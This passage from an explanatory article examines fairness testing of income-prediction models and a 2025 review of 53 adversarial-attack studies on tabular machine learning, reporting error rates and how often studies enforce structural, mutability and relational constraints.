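The unanimous result is weak evidence that the records were realistic. The students had tried to make them realistic, and the survey apparently included no impossible records to test whether the judges would reject them. Even 12 independent acceptances would be consistent with people rejecting up to 22% of such records. The students also disagreed about what the fields mean. Some thought a separated person could still be listed as a husband or wife.

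The split over similarity matters for fairness testing. A record of a woman with less education may be realistic, but a lower predicted income for her doesn't show that the model treats women unfairly. Asking people only whether a record could exist would miss this problem.

Yu and colleagues also checked 100 automatically generated test cases themselves. The generator changed only the person's sex, so a husband could become a woman still listed as a husband. The researchers adjusted the related fields by hand and reran the model. They report a false-positive rate of 20.4% and a false-negative rate of 27.5%, which fit the following counts.

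| | Unfair after adjustment | Fair after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Looked unfair before | 37 | 10 |
| Looked fair before | 14 | 39 |

In one of the ten false alarms, the model predicted a high income for a married man and a low one for the same record with the sex changed. When "husband" was also changed to "wife", it predicted a high income for both. The 14 missed cases are easier to overlook because the generator doesn't flag them. It never compared the man's record with a realistic record for a woman, so it missed the difference in the model's predictions. Checking counterexamples afterwards would remove the false alarms but wouldn't find these cases. The sample is small and the researchers chose the adjustments, but both kinds of error come from leaving out a simple link between two fields.

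### What 53 attack studies cover

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) surveys how researchers handle domain rules. The team searched four databases in early 2025, followed citations and kept 53 studies that introduced new attacks on tabular models. Of these, 44 gave at least some consideration to whether altered records were feasible, in the attack or its evaluation.

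| What the study considered | Studies (of 53) |
|---|---|
| Structural constraints | 38 |
| Mutability constraints | 33 |
| Relational constraints | 28 |
| All three kinds of constraint | 13 |
| Whether the record looks plausible | 11 |
| Whether the correct answer stays the same | 6 |

Relational constraints are the least common of the three kinds, probably because they take the most work. Thirteen studies include all three kinds, and about 12 or 13 would be expected to if each kind were included independently at the frequencies in the table. The figures therefore give no sign that studies that include one kind are more likely to include the others.

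The counts also group together studies that handled constraints very differently. Of the 28 studies with relational constraints, 19 enforced them explicitly, for example with a solver or a repair step, and 13 used indirect methods, mostly generative models; some did both. Two of the 11 studies on plausibility only rounded values that had to be whole numbers and kept values within their ranges, which structural constraints already require.

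Some datasets, such as the anonymised card payments in *FraudBench*, have no known rules to enforce, so a missing constraint isn't always a fault. The review also left out attacks that alter objects before software extracts their features, so it can't show how often researchers build real pages or programs.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that researchers also disagree about whether an attack must leave a record's correct label unchanged. Kireev and colleagues argue that an attack still matters if it gets the attacker what they want, even if the correct label changes. This is reasonable for a fraudster who keeps the money either way, but less convincing for an applicant who has really become a safer borrower, because approving that person is not a mistake.

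The review describes what researchers chose to include in new attacks up to early 2025. Its figure of 13 out of 53 doesn't show how many deployed models have been tested properly or are unsafe, how often people attack them, or how many attacks succeed. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite the bank study as an exception because it measures success by the money at stake, while most studies report only how often a model is wrong. Assessing deployed systems would require data from the companies that run them, such as how many applications their checks reject and how many of those come from typing errors, fraud or genuine customers.
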